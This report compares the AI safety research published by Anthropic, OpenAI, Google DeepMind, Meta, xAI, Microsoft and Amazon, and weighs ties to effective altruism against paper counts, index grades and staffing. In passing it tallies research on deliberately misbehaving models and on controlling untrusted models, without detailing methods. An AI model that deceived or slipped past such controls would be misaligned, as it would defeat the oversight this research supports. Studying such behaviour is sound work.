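# Safety research at Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon compared with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

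## The question, and how close each company is to effective altruism

Seven large Western companies build or finance advanced AI. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, develops the Llama and Muse models, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops Grok. Microsoft and Amazon build their own models and have also invested in other AI laboratories. All seven talk about safety, but some publish far more research on it than others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the most on catastrophic risk. They also have the best-documented links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people treat disaster from advanced AI as a top priority. One explanation is that the movement's people and money produced the research, and that a rich Western company without them would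 not have done it.

Companies use the word "safety" for almost any work that prevents problems with a product, so this report uses two narrower terms. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes interpretability (working out what a model is computing from its internal states), scalable oversight (finding ways for people to supervise systems on tasks too hard to check directly), and experiments in which researchers train a model to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. Frontier-risk work is broader. It covers research, testing and policy that address large-scale harm from the most capable models, whether through misuse or loss of control, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A paper on biased hiring recommendations is useful but belongs to neither category.

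A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risk, has outside experts grade nine AI companies, shows how much these frameworks vary. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while one of Anthropic's two frameworks starts at more than 50 deaths in a single incident or a billion dollars in damage. Meta and xAI also have frameworks, so having one does not distinguish companies close to effective altruism from those far from it. Companies also have frameworks partly because of the law. California, for example, requires large developers to review theirs at least once a year. No such law requires companies to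 publish alignment research, so that research is better evidence of the influence of people who care about the subject.

### The movement and the hypothesis

Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. It has no leader or membership test. Its philosophical roots are in Oxford, and Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea* (2026), a reprinted leader from The Economist, remarks on how fast it spread from there to people in power. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the movement took shape about fifteen years ago and grew steadily until 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, until then the movement's best-known figure, turned out to be a fraudster. Zachary Robinson, who heads the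 Centre for Effective Altruism, told the reporter that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health has for years received much more money.

Effective altruists came to AI through their way of choosing causes. They ask how important, tractable and neglected a problem is, and for a long time hardly anyone worked on controlling very capable AI. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounts that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give away a Facebook fortune, was funding AI safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is also Transformer's main funder, as the outlet discloses. The movement funded a small field and supplied it with recruits, some of whom went to work for companies, so it could plausibly have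 influenced those companies through them.

If being in the West were enough to produce safety research, all seven companies should publish it. If the research depended on the presence of effective altruists, only the three companies with ties to the movement (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) should publish it, and Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon should not. A company with weak ties and a serious body of alignment research would be evidence against the movement's importance, and so would a company with strong ties and no such research. If only the three companies with ties published safety research, that would show that location is not enough. It would not prove that the ties caused the research, since the three companies may share other traits that matter more.

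Western AI includes more than these seven companies. In early 2024, Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told VentureBeat that he did not think large language models posed an existential threat, and he criticised effective altruism's reasoning at some length. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs in Tel Aviv described his firm as an outsider to the movement, in which he saw both thoughtful attention to responsible use and some ungrounded fear-mongering. Both men had some concern about misuse, but their remarks show that a developer can work in the same market, with much the same technology, without sharing the worry that drives frontier-risk research.

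### Anthropic, and the trouble with denials

This comparison counts five kinds of documented link as ties to effective altruism. A company's founders or directors may belong to the movement or sympathise with it. The movement's backers may have donated to the company or invested in it, or, more loosely, the company may have invested in a firm that has ties. Its staff may have come through the movement or through MATS, a mentorship programme for new AI safety researchers. The company may take advice from someone close to the movement, or it may train and pay outside researchers to work on safety.

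Anthropic has nearly all of these. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was following the charity evaluator GiveWell by 2008 and two years later wrote a post for its blog about where to send $10,000 (Shultz, 2026, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, drawing on New York Times reporting). Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, remembers sharing a car with Amodei when both were doctoral students and spending the ride discussing which charitable causes do the most good, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A third, Ben Mann, published a post in 2019 explaining why he now identified as an effective altruist. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, Transformer reports, and Amodei and the co-founder Jack Clark have also signed the movement's public pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income.

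Much of Anthropic's start-up money came from wealthy technology executives close to effective altruism, including Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (VentureBeat, July 2023, quoting the New York Times). Many early employees were effective altruists too. Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation and has long-standing ties to the movement, was on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until the end of 2023. The trust is a body of outsiders with a role in governing the company. In January 2025 Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The company did not announce the appointment, but a spokesperson confirmed it after Fortune (2025) noticed it.

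Karnofsky, one of effective altruism's best-known figures, went on to lead the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version, published in February 2026, dropped the company's earlier promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. The Future of Life Institute marked this down as a retreat, while Anthropic argued that holding back alone, whatever competitors did, could make things worse. A company's tie to the movement is therefore evidence that people who worry about catastrophe have a say in its safety policy, but doesn't show what they will decide.

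The Amodeis play down the connection. Dario Amodei said on a New York Times podcast in 2023 that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and thought it was "a bit of an outdated" term. Shultz, who dislikes the movement and thinks the siblings are being evasive, points to their history with GiveWell and to Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding website, where she and Karnofsky said they were excited about effective altruism.

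A person can take a great deal from effective altruism and still not want the name, which has become a liability, first because of Bankman-Fried and then because of the Trump administration. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the administration's attacks on the movement for promoting AI "doom". eNCA reports that one White House memo accused it of preferring to save "shrimp over families", and the presidential adviser David Sacks described groups tied to it as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". An executive whose company needs the government's goodwill has good reason to keep a public distance from the movement, so executives' descriptions of themselves are weak evidence that they have no ties to it. Hostile commentators, in turn, have a reason to exaggerate those ties.

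Employees' actions are harder to misrepresent than their statements. In early 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. By Transformer's count, that was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory, so those four had at most about fourteen registrants in total. This was one event in one city, and Google DeepMind is based in London. The count also isn't adjusted for company size. Still, few other figures compare several of these companies, and the gap between Anthropic and the rest of the supposedly "tied" group is very large.

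AI companies can also influence effective altruism. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) says in its subtitle that the movement "has grown too close to AI companies". If Anthropic's staff become the movement's largest donors, as their pledges suggest they might, it will get harder to tell whether the movement is influencing the company or being influenced by it.

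### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's ties to effective altruism are mostly in the past. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in March 2017. The journalist Karen Hao, who reported from inside the company for MIT Technology Review in 2020, wrote that many employees went to the same parties and subscribed to the movement's philosophy. In July 2023 Jan Leike, then head of alignment, reportedly identified with the movement. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had taken a course from 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, but criticised effective altruism after the FTX scandal. VentureBeat compiled all of this that summer. A few months later OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman, and VentureBeat observed that every director who was not an employee had connections to effective altruism, though "connections" may mean anything from conviction to acquaintance. Several of these people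 have since left the company.

Google DeepMind falls in the middle. Its early contacts with the movement were social and intellectual. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, has spoken at effective altruism conferences, and groups of its staff have attended them. Two safety researchers at the laboratory, which Google bought in 2014, identified as effective altruists in VentureBeat's 2023 survey of the laboratories: Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar. Nobody has documented effective altruists on its board, or a grant of the sort that OpenAI received. Google DeepMind counts as connected if all that matters is whether a company has ties to the movement. If the amount of safety research a company publishes depends on how strong those ties are, one would expect Google DeepMind to publish noticeably less than Anthropic, which is a more demanding test.

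### Four companies with few known ties

The label "low-tie" does not fit xAI neatly. In July 2023 Musk took on Dan Hendrycks as an adviser to the new company. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. VentureBeat reported that the center received over 90% of its funding via Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks had also become interested in AI safety through 80,000 Hours, but he told the Boston Globe that he was never an adherent, and that AI safety "can, and does, stand apart from effective altruism".

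His distinction is fair, and it complicates the whole comparison. A researcher can spend a career on catastrophic risk, with the movement's money, without accepting its ethics. Worry about catastrophe probably predicts what a company publishes better than the ethics do. Musk has that worry too. He has called the writings of William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, "a close match for my philosophy", and VentureBeat listed him among the billionaires who had given heavily to effective altruism and to work on existential risk. So xAI began with a sympathetic founder and an adviser who was central to the field. But an adviser does not write a company's papers, and there is no sign that xAI also hired a group of people who shared his and Musk's concern.

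Moskovitz, whose fortune has funded so much of the effective altruism movement, co-founded Facebook. Meta therefore meets the definition of having a founder with an EA link, and its link is stronger than Google DeepMind's. The link means almost nothing in practice, because Moskovitz left Facebook long before it became an AI developer, and there is no evidence that he has any say in its AI work. Counting ties as if they all mattered equally would be misleading.

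Microsoft's and Amazon's known links to effective altruism are through their investments. According to Shultz, Bloomberg named both companies, along with Google, among Anthropic's largest private investors when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Microsoft had backed OpenAI years earlier, and the ties had a small but visible effect there. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team there worried that the model might reach human-level intelligence, which delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months. This account comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in The Information, so it deserves some caution.

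An investment of this kind is weak evidence about who works at Microsoft or Amazon, but it makes the companies harder to compare. Shareholders that do little safety research of their own have helped pay for some of the safety research that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. One could read that as free-riding or as a sensible division of labour, and the investment alone is not enough to decide between the two.

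### Who trains and pays outside researchers

MATS is the closest thing the field has to a standard entry route. It is a twelve-week fellowship in alignment, security and governance that gives each fellow a mentor, a stipend, housing and a computing budget. Each cohort has roughly 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS advertises on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Its call there for early 2027 lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

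The same three companies are among the employers MATS names for its former fellows. In an earlier call, MATS reported that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, more than 200 of them at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, government institutes and non-profits. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are not named, but the list ends in "and more", so their absence proves little. The figure is also not split by employer. A separate survey of 123 former fellows suggests how the programme helps people into jobs: 32 credited it with research or technical skill, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Participation was voluntary, and successful alumni are more likely to reply. Even so, supplying mentors lets a company assess candidates over a long period and gives those candidates someone inside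 who can vouch for them.

The Future of Life Institute reviewed this support at each company, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic runs its own four-month fellowship, mentors at MATS both alone and jointly with OpenAI, and gives outside safety researchers free use of its models, usually $1,000 worth. OpenAI has a similar scheme and has committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind has its own group of mentors at MATS. The Future of Life Institute also credits it with a grant fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, but cites a third-party directory rather than the company, so the sum is less certain than the mentoring.

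The Institute identified no formal mentorship programme at Meta or xAI, and no dedicated grants from either company for outside safety research. Meta gave external evaluators access to versions of its Muse Spark model before release, but the Institute lists no such access for xAI.

### The ties side by side

In the table, "strong" means several people, a large sum or a formal programme, and "some" means a single or indirect link. "None found" means someone looked and found no link, and "unknown" means there is no evidence either way.

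| Company | Founders and directors | Money | Staff | Advisers | Support for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong: founders' pledges and a co-founder's declaration, per Transformer | Strong: early investors, per VentureBeat | Strong: many early hires, per VentureBeat | Unknown | Strong: MATS and own fellowship, per Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI | Strong in 2023: outside directors, per VentureBeat | Strong: 2017 grant, per VentureBeat | Strong up to 2023, per VentureBeat | Unknown | Strong: MATS and $7.5 million, per Future of Life Institute |
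| Google DeepMind | Some: Hassabis's conference talks, per VentureBeat | Some: Google's stake in Anthropic, per Shultz | Some: two named researchers, per VentureBeat | Unknown | Strong: MATS, per Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | Some: Musk's sympathy and giving, per VentureBeat | Unknown | Unknown: only a pooled conference count, per Transformer | Some: Hendrycks in 2023, per VentureBeat | None found, per Future of Life Institute |
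| Meta | Some, in name only: Moskovitz, per Transformer | Unknown | Unknown: only a pooled conference count, per Transformer | Unknown | No mentoring or grants found, per Future of Life Institute |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Some: stakes in OpenAI, per 凤凰网, and Anthropic, per Shultz | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | Unknown | Some: stake in Anthropic, per Shultz | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

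The column on outside researchers warrants the most caution. Mentoring at MATS links a company to a community that overlaps with effective altruism, but it is also something that companies with large safety teams do, so counting it as a cause of safety research is close to circular. Without that column, Anthropic and OpenAI still have much closer ties to effective altruism than the rest, but Google DeepMind does not. It then differs from xAI mainly in having known effective altruists on its research staff, while xAI has the only documented adviser in the table. If Google DeepMind and xAI publish very different amounts of safety research, sympathy among their leaders cannot explain the difference, and the people doing the research become the likelier explanation.

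Microsoft and Amazon count as having few ties to effective altruism because almost nothing is known about their ties, and nobody seems to have looked very hard. VentureBeat's 2023 survey, Transformer's conference count and the Future of Life Institute's index all left both companies out. Companies of their size very probably employ some effective altruists, but it is not known whether any of those employees work on AI safety or have a say in it.

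## How much safety research each company publishes

Most of the research that AI companies publish on extreme risks comes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's index lists 127 such items from nine companies between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2026, and 114 come from these three. Anthropic has 46, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28. Meta has 9 and xAI has none. The index does not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

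This narrow count includes only work relevant to extreme risks. A broad count adds papers on reliability, bias, privacy and security. The order of the top three companies depends on which count is used, and on a broad count Microsoft may well publish as much safety research as Anthropic.

### Counting only extreme risks

The Future of Life Institute's list includes only work that is "plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse". It covers interpretability, scalable oversight, tests for dangerous capabilities, experiments with deliberately misbehaving models, and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training). It excludes papers about making models more capable and papers about hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Code, data and other tools can qualify, but companies nearly always release them with a paper,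 so the total is in practice a count of papers.

The list also leaves out model cards, which companies publish alongside new models to report their tests and safeguards. Even extensive testing therefore isn't counted if a company reports it only in a model card.

| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
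| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2026, to May 31 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

The other three companies in the index, DeepSeek and Z.ai of China and Mistral of France, have no entries in any year.

Anthropic ranks first only because of 2025, when it published more than Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Google DeepMind was well ahead in 2023, and the three were nearly level in 2024. Without 2025, Google DeepMind would have 31 papers, Anthropic 26 and OpenAI 19. These numbers are small enough that one productive team or one change in a company's publication policy could change the ranking.

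The gap between Meta and the other three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is harder to attribute to chance. In every full year, Meta published fewer than half as many papers as the least productive of the three. It came closest in 2024, with five papers against eleven each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta has done better so far in 2026, with three papers in the first five months against OpenAI's five, but those numbers are too small to show whether it is catching up.

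### How reliable the list is

Zach Stein-Perlman, who graded AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, collected the papers behind these figures up to July 2025. Staff at the Future of Life Institute then extended his list to May 2026 and added five companies, including xAI. So xAI's zero comes from the Institute's own search, while most of the entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta reflect Stein-Perlman's judgement. If the Institute was stricter or more lenient than he was, the difference would affect the figures for 2025 and 2026.

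When Stein-Perlman first put the list online, covering 2023 and 2024, he called it unreliable and said he had not been consistent about what to include. He had wanted safety researchers to score every paper so that he could compare the companies on quality as well as quantity, but he dropped the idea because he expected to have trouble finding scorers. The list therefore counts a minor paper the same as one that opens up a new line of research.

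He also did not adjust for company size. He thought a small company deserved more credit than a large one for the same amount of research, but found size too hard to measure. Adjusting for it would probably widen Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind, which has many people working on science and other things besides chatbots.

A bigger problem is that Stein-Perlman mostly ignored work that companies did with outside researchers, such as papers by the MATS fellows whom Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentor. This also undercounts any company whose researchers usually write with university colleagues. The totals for the leading companies are therefore likely too low, perhaps by a lot, and Meta's may be too.

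Stein-Perlman built partly on an earlier, less selective list by Delaney, Guest and Williams. Their *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search arXiv, the server where most machine-learning researchers post their papers. They included a paper if it could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident, and if a company had either put it on its own site or employed its first author. They later issued a corrected version because a fault in their code had caused them to miss some relevant papers.

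Delaney and colleagues counted papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because these were arguably the leading developers of advanced AI. They noted that Meta and Microsoft would also qualify by some measures, but did not count those companies' papers. Their list therefore could not have shown much safety research at a company with few ties to effective altruism, because it covered no such company.

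### Whether human feedback counts as safety

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers by subject. The largest group, with 31 papers, concerns better ways of using people's judgements to train a model. In the standard method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more pleasant and useful, so a company has good reason to work on it even if nobody there worries about catastrophe. This makes it hard to decide what counts as safety research, and Delaney and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between making models safer and making them more capable.

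Meta's total depends heavily on this boundary. Its researchers have published dozens of papers that they describe as alignment, and some of these resemble Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model judges answers against a written set of principles. Counting such work as safety research would put Meta's total well above nine papers. A fair count that excludes it as ordinary product development would also have to exclude some papers from Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule based on researchers' stated reasons for their work will tend to favour companies whose staff talk about extreme risks.

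Of the remaining papers in the 2024 list, nineteen are about interpretability, ten about making models behave reliably when they meet unusual inputs, and nine about testing for dangerous capabilities. Delaney and colleagues found only one paper on deliberately misbehaving models, and none on keeping control of a model that its developers do not trust.

### A broader count

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much wider definition of safety research in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these papers as research on safety and reliability. The companies contributed to 383 of the 1,178 and the universities to 795.

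They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers that mentioned language models or similar terms in the title or abstract. They kept those that also contained at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "privacy", "testing" and "evaluation". Then they had an OpenAI language model check whether each paper concerned safety or reliability and assign it to one of eight categories. These include alignment and interpretability, but also ethics and bias, privacy and security, and policy. A paper that measures how well models perform on a benchmark can count as testing. Many of these papers have no bearing on catastrophe and would be left out of the narrow count.

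Strauss and colleagues also accounted for collaborations, which Stein-Perlman had mostly set aside. They used fractional authorship, which gives each institution a share of a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. If three of a paper's five authors work at Microsoft and two at Stanford, Microsoft gets 0.6 of the paper and Stanford gets 0.4, and the citations are divided the same way. With this adjustment, the companies' 383 safety papers count as 255.

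The adjusted totals for generative-AI papers on all subjects are 969 for Google DeepMind, 369 for Microsoft, 64 each for Meta and OpenAI, and 62 for Anthropic. Microsoft published about six times as many of these papers as Anthropic, but most of Microsoft's were not about safety.

About a sixth of the five companies' combined papers concerned safety and reliability. At that rate, Microsoft would have published about 62 safety papers. The true number is probably lower, because Anthropic and OpenAI likely devoted more than a sixth of their work to safety, which would raise the average. If every paper from those two were about safety, the rate for the other three companies would be about 9%, and Microsoft would have about 34. Both of these rough estimates assume that Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind devote similar proportions of their research to safety, which may be wrong. But Anthropic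 published only 62 papers of any kind, so Microsoft could plausibly have published as many safety papers as Anthropic did.

Meta's count of 64 papers is certainly too low. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and lacked some of OpenAI's, so Strauss and colleagues collected both companies' research from their websites, but they did not do this for Meta. They also counted every research post on Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites as generative-AI research, unless it promoted a product or only repeated a paper, so these two companies got credit for informal work and the others did not. They left out xAI and Amazon.

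The companies and universities rank differently by citations than by number of papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind also publishes more such papers than any of those universities. For generative-AI research in general, Strauss and colleagues found an average of 278 citations per paper at OpenAI, 196 at Meta, 131 at Anthropic, 72 at Google DeepMind and 32 at Microsoft. On average, other researchers cite Meta's few papers much more than Microsoft's many. Citations are a poor guide to how much a paper reduces risk, and a famous paper about a new model can raise a company's average.

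Strauss and colleagues chose a broad definition partly because they think companies pay too much attention to models in the laboratory and too little to what happens when people use them. Only about 4% of the companies' papers dealt with subjects such as medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion and hallucinations. Someone who shares their priorities would think a count limited to extreme risks measures the wrong thing. But the narrow count is more useful for judging whether effective altruists influence what companies publish, because the movement's AI safety work is mainly about extreme risks.

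In another broad count, Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the largest producers of articles related to AI safety are Google, Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford University. Carnegie Mellon moves into first place when only highly cited articles count.

### Papers at the main conferences

Machine-learning researchers present much of their best work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The three conferences accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not including NeurIPS 2026. A language model read all the titles and abstracts and classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. It used separate classes for fairness and for truthfulness and reliability, so its definition of safety was narrower than that of Strauss and colleagues. But a paper could still count as AI safety if it had little to do with extreme risks.

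Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 of these safety papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Anthropic has the most papers in the narrow count but the fewest of the three here. One reason is that the period starts in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. Another is that Anthropic publishes a lot of its research on its own websites, and this count leaves out work that was never submitted to a conference. Some kinds of safety research rarely appear at conferences. Only five of the 2,328 papers were mainly about models that deliberately misbehave and nine about controlling untrusted models, compared with 657 on interpretability.

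The conference figures also depend heavily on whether collaborations are counted. Google DeepMind's researchers were named on 107 papers but led only 42 of them. A count that ignores collaborations would miss most of the other 65, which were led by people elsewhere.

About 600 of the safety papers have a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, and roughly 1,700 do not. The search for links used a fixed list of organisations, so a company missing from that list would get no credit for its staff's papers. The conference data are therefore weak evidence that a company outside the safety community does little safety research. The share of papers with a link fell from five out of nine in 2019 to 150 out of 954 in 2026. Most of the recent growth has come from people with no obvious connection to the organisations that built the field.

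### What companies keep to themselves

All these counts exclude unpublished research. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may hold safety research back because it can help a competitor improve its models, because details of a safeguard can help an attacker get round it, or because nobody wants to take the time to write a paper.

Companies can also change how much of their research they publish. Strauss and colleagues found some sign that AI research groups published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind, and they mention reporting that it may have held work back for competitive reasons. The fall was in generative-AI research as a whole, but the same caution could affect safety papers. Google DeepMind's papers in the narrow count fell from 13 in 2023 to nine in 2025, so it may have done less safety research or just published less of it.

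xAI could in principle have unpublished safety research too. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, however, so a large hidden programme seems unlikely.

### Grades and scores

Published safety research is only one of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, which range from whistleblower protection to tests for dangerous capabilities. The Institute gave a panel of seven experts evidence on all 37. The experts graded the subjects they knew about and decided how much weight each indicator deserved, and the Institute averaged their grades.

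Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that few of the grades that winter were above a C. Between the two editions, about half a year apart, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

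xAI's grade may have fallen partly because the company discloses so little. It did not return the Future of Life Institute's company survey this time, though it had for every earlier edition. The Institute relies mostly on public information and acknowledges that it has trouble telling a secretive company from a careless one. It also added indicators on safety incidents and military use in 2026, so the new grades do not measure exactly the same things as the earlier ones.

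The grades for existential safety, the part of the index that includes published research, do not follow the paper counts closely. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+, even though Anthropic had 18 more papers. Meta, with nine papers, and xAI, with none, both got an F. Panellists also had to consider whether a company had a credible plan for controlling very capable AI. The Future of Life Institute could not find an explicit strategy for that at any of the companies, and publishing a lot of research evidently did not make up for this.

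Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, is more useful here because it scores safety research separately and includes Microsoft. In July 2025, Anthropic scored 68% for "boosting safety research", Google DeepMind 56%, OpenAI 37%, Meta 28%, Microsoft 15%, DeepSeek 8% and xAI 0%. Companies earned points for publishing research on extreme risks and for giving outside researchers mentoring and deep access to models.

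Meta does much better on this measure than in the paper count, with about a third as many papers as OpenAI but three-quarters of OpenAI's score. This may be partly because the measure gives points for access to models. Meta has released many models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, anyone can download and study. DeepSeek also releases its weights, and it scored 8% without a single paper in the narrow count. If access does explain part of Meta's score, Meta earned that part through a business decision that happened to help safety researchers.

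On AI Lab Watch's scorecard, xAI and Microsoft both scored 3% overall, but only Microsoft got any credit for research, which made up most of its total. xAI scored 28% for sharing information about risks, a category in which Microsoft got nothing. Research also made up most of Meta's overall 5%. About a third of Anthropic's 27% came from research, and a larger share came from its assessment of risks.

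In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. He based the scores and their weights largely on his own judgement. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so there is no comparable score for the period when Meta's grade rose and xAI's fell.

### Safety staff

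Counting safety staff would avoid the problem of unpublished research, but the available figures are very rough. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) estimated how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts her count at about 373 full-time staff out of more than 11,000, or 3.4%.

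Mentat also puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three, but doesn't make clear whether these figures are Olson's. If they are, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, fewer than OpenAI alone, yet they published three times as many papers as OpenAI in the narrow count. Either OpenAI's safety staff publish much less, or the word "safety" covers different jobs at different companies. The second is a serious possibility, because a person who removes abusive content and a person who studies deceptive models might both have "safety" in their job title.

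The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies how many technical staff they had on teams devoted mainly to safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting more than ten people, who work on the immediate safety of its products.

### How the ranking changes

The table gives the Future of Life Institute's narrow count and latest overall grades, the paper totals from Strauss and colleagues, and AI Lab Watch's research scores from July 2025. The paper totals, in the second column of figures, cover all subjects, so they show how much a company publishes overall, not how much it publishes on safety.

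| Company | Extreme-risk papers, 2023 to May 2026 | All generative-AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety research score, July 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 62 | 68% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 969 | 56% | C |
| OpenAI | 28 | 64 | 37% | C |
| Meta | 9 | 64, an undercount | 28% | D+ |
| xAI | 0 | Not covered | 0% | F |
| Microsoft | Not covered | 369 | 15% | Not covered |
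| Amazon | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Microsoft's rank depends the most on how safety research is defined. It publishes many papers, probably including a substantial number on safety in the broad sense, but Stein-Perlman gave it barely half of Meta's score for research on extreme risks. Google DeepMind ranks first or second however papers are counted, even though it has much weaker ties to effective altruism than Anthropic. Meta ranks below the three leading companies on every safety measure in the table, but the gap is smaller when the measure includes help for outside researchers.

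Amazon's row is empty because of how the trackers choose companies. The Future of Life Institute focuses on companies that develop the most capable models, which it identifies partly from a public leaderboard, and includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Strauss and colleagues chose institutions that had made significant contributions to research. A company can spend heavily on AI without meeting either criterion. xAI has a zero because somebody looked for its papers and found none, but nobody has looked for Amazon's, so these trackers give no reason to rank Amazon above or below xAI.

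## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: what a large safety programme publishes

Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish the most research on extreme risks, so their work is the standard for judging Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Much of their research concerns failures that researchers expect from future models, and some of it has no obvious use in a product.

### How the two companies organise the work

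According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has separate teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards against misuse, and "red teaming", which means probing new models for dangerous abilities. Their agenda goes back to 2023, when the company listed six long-term research areas, including interpretability, scalable oversight and tests for dangerous failures. It didn't know how hard alignment would be, so it described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases. In 2025 Dario Amodei set a goal of having interpretability tools that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

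Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) connects this research to decisions about models. A Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, based on risk assessments. Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. At least 200 employees see the full text, and in some circumstances outside experts must review it.

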